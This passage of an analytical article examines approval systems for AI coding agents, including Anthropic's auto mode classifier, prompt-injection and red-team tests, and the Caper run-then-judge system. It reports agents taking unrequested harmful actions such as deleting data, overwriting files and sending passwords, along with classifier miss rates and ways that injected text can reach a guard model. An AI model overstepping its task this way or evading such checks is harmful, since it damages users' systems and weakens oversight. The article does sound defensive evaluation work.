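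### Anthropic's later tests

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it also published a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

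The comparison is useful because the harm was real, but it has weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and people who stay with manual approval may do riskier work. Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the figures aren't rates for all sessions. One of its own models graded the harm. Users in manual mode could also have broad rules that let commands skip approval. Auto mode suspends those rules, so some of the improvement may come from checking more commands rather than judging each one better.

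Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the pilot. After seeing a first set of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

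Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used one of the sets to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvements carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

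Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, and the company tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

The result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the same attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, so auto mode had very few to block.

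Ten attempts at one scenario are also weaker evidence than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. If the repeats mostly gave the same result, the test amounts to about 72 independent trials, and zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

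### Running the command before deciding

Auto mode judges a command without knowing what it will do. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built for their study of approval, runs the command first. It works in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there once, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and access to sensitive files.
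4. It gives the report to a separate model, together with the user's task, the agent's history and the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, an agent ran a project script that was supposed to check which outside packages the project used. The command looked harmless, but the report showed that the script had read a password file and then tried to contact other computers, and the model blocked it.

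The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a routine command secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Caper inside Claude Code | Caper |
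|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER: ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| SABER: completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| YoloFS-Ext: ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | 17.6% | 7.8% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| Harmless twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns, where only the method of approval differs. In both, an OpenAI model made the decisions and another company's model was the agent, so the auto mode figures don't show how the classifier performs with Anthropic's models.

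Caper's advantage is largest on YoloFS-Ext, as expected, because the harm in that benchmark isn't visible from the command alone. The 1.0% of twins blocked is one task out of 102. On SABER, Caper completed fewer tasks safely than the agent did with no approval, because more tasks ended in a refusal or a question to the user. Some of that caution was presumably justified, but SABER has no harmless twins, so nobody can tell how much.

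The report of observed effects also didn't compensate for a weak model. With a less capable approver, it cut false blocks on the twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

YoloFS shows the agent its own changes and relies on it to reverse any damage. On YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% of YoloFS runs ended in harm, over four times Caper's rate. On SABER, the rate was 21.2%, slightly worse than with no approval, because an agent can't take back a password it has sent.

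For the same reason, Caper depends on cutting off the network. It runs each command before anyone has approved it, so a command with internet access could send out a secret before the model saw the report. But many ordinary commands need the network, for example to download a package. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to approved sites, or having a proxy answer requests with placeholders. A command could still send out a secret through an approved site that accepts uploads.

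In the running example, Caper could safely run the stranger's tests, but it couldn't try out posting the comment, because the trial would post a real comment on the real site. The proposed comment would still have to wait in a staging area.

### Whether the same text can fool both models

Wang and colleagues describe using one language model to guard another as a circular dependency, because an attacker's text that can take over the agent may also take over the guard. They support this with a study in which specialised judging models lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The study gives a reason to distrust such models, but it doesn't test whether one prompt injection can fool both the agent and the guard.

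The claim is most plausible when the guard reads the same material as the agent, which auto mode is designed to avoid. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send someone a file of passwords. The classifier receives the agent's attempt to send the file, which the user didn't request, but not the page itself. The attacker's text can still reach the classifier if a hijacked agent copies it into its commands.

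When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as though a user had written them, so anything in them appears authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the user actually said.

Hiding text from the classifier also hides facts. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The problem is more serious when an agent works with strangers' code, because the agent reads the code but the classifier doesn't receive it. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a tool included in the project. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, and the tool overwrote a source file.

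Giving the approver more text doesn't always help, though. Anthropic's classifier became worse at spotting overreach when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. In Caper's tests on YoloFS-Ext, a model that received only the command and its observed effects let through 1.0% of the harm, compared with 7.8% when it also had the full conversation. That benchmark treats destroying the protected file as wrong whatever the user has said, but in real work the user may have wanted the file deleted, so the approver needs at least the user's request.

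These results suggest that the approving model should see the user's request and an independent record of effects, but not the stranger's text. The record could still contain an attacker's words, for instance inside a changed file. Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get around it.

Some decisions require reading the untrusted work. An approving model that never sees the stranger's code can check that the reviewing agent's comment contains no password and goes to the right pull request. To check whether the function accepts 29 February 1900, it has to read the function and any misleading comment above it. A model that reads untrusted text is safer if it can reject proposals but not approve them. If the text misleads it into passing a bad proposal, the proposal still goes to the maintainer, who is no worse off than without the model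 unless the extra check has made her less careful.

### Can a model replace the person?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that people must take part in these decisions, given what models can currently do. They gave four reasons besides the circularity. Users' requests are imprecise. Only the user knows some of the information needed to interpret them. A limit the user states directly is more reliable than one a model infers. None of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

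The point about products is now out of date. Auto mode does something very close to what they said no product did, and it soon became a default setting. But popularity was never strong evidence about safety, so auto mode's spread doesn't show that it is safe.

Their point about missing information is much stronger, and Anthropic's own misses support it. A more capable model might be better at noticing that "clean up" is ambiguous, but if the user never said whether she meant the branches on the server, the model has to ask her. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%.

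Anthropic instead compares the classifier with users who click through permission prompts. It claims the classifier does better, and the tester study supports that for obviously dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues would probably not object, since they describe users facing constant prompts as "OK-button machines". They want to redesign how people take part, as browser makers did when most users ignored their security warnings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

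The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. An attentive user has information the model can't have, but she contributes very little once she stops reading the proposals. The evidence favours the classifier for routine steps. When an action is irreversible and its acceptability depends on what the user wants, it makes sense to ask her, as long as this happens rarely enough that she still reads the question. None of these studies compared a classifier with attentive people who saw complete proposals for the same actions, a comparison that would settle more of the dispute.

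### Why a person added so little to the classifier

In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers missed 910, and 110 got past both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been:

```
1,053 × (116 / 1,053) × (910 / 1,053) ≈ 100
```

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because both had only the command's text to judge by, and some dangerous commands look less alarming than others. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, about ten fewer commands would have got through.

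The testers' low catch rate mattered far more than the overlap between their mistakes and the classifier's. Users of Hossain and colleagues' ledger caught 75.8% of harmful requests. A reviewer with that catch rate would have missed only about 28 of the 116 if her mistakes were independent of the classifier's.

The two checks should make less similar mistakes if they use different evidence. The harmful and harmless twins in YoloFS-Ext have identical commands, so a second reader of the command, human or model, can't tell them apart any better than the first. A reader who sees a record of the deleted files can tell them apart. Similarly, a maintainer who reviews a finished patch and its test results has different evidence from a classifier that judged each command along the way.

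### When a person reviews only the finished pull request

Many teams now automate the steps and have a person review the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests to review.

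This keeps a central part of the propose-not-execute design, because the code doesn't reach the main branch until a person approves it. Auto mode has a rule against pushing directly to the main branch, but the model that applies the rule will sometimes get it wrong, so the agent still shouldn't hold a credential that can change that branch.

With this design, humans no longer control what the agent does before it opens the pull request. During those seven hours, the agent may have contacted websites, run strangers' code or read private files, with only the classifier restricting it. Rejecting the pull request in the morning doesn't undo any of this, and the reviewer may not find out about it, because the patch shows only the code changes.

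A list of the actions that auto mode's classifier blocked would give a reviewer reason to look more closely at some of the work. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so the list would usually be empty. It would also omit any harmful actions that the classifier allowed.

Faster agents also produce more to review. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers don't get more time, automating permission prompts leaves them less time for each pull request, and that review is the one human check left.

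The customers in Vorwerck's account still approve some actions manually. An engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic presumably chose customers who like the product, which makes their caution stronger evidence than their praise.

The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, he switches it off and reads each review before it goes out. A reviewing agent needs the same human check because its finished work is the comment, and it may never produce a pull request for someone to inspect at the end. If software approves the comment as a routine step, the maintainer has no chance to read it before the contributor does.
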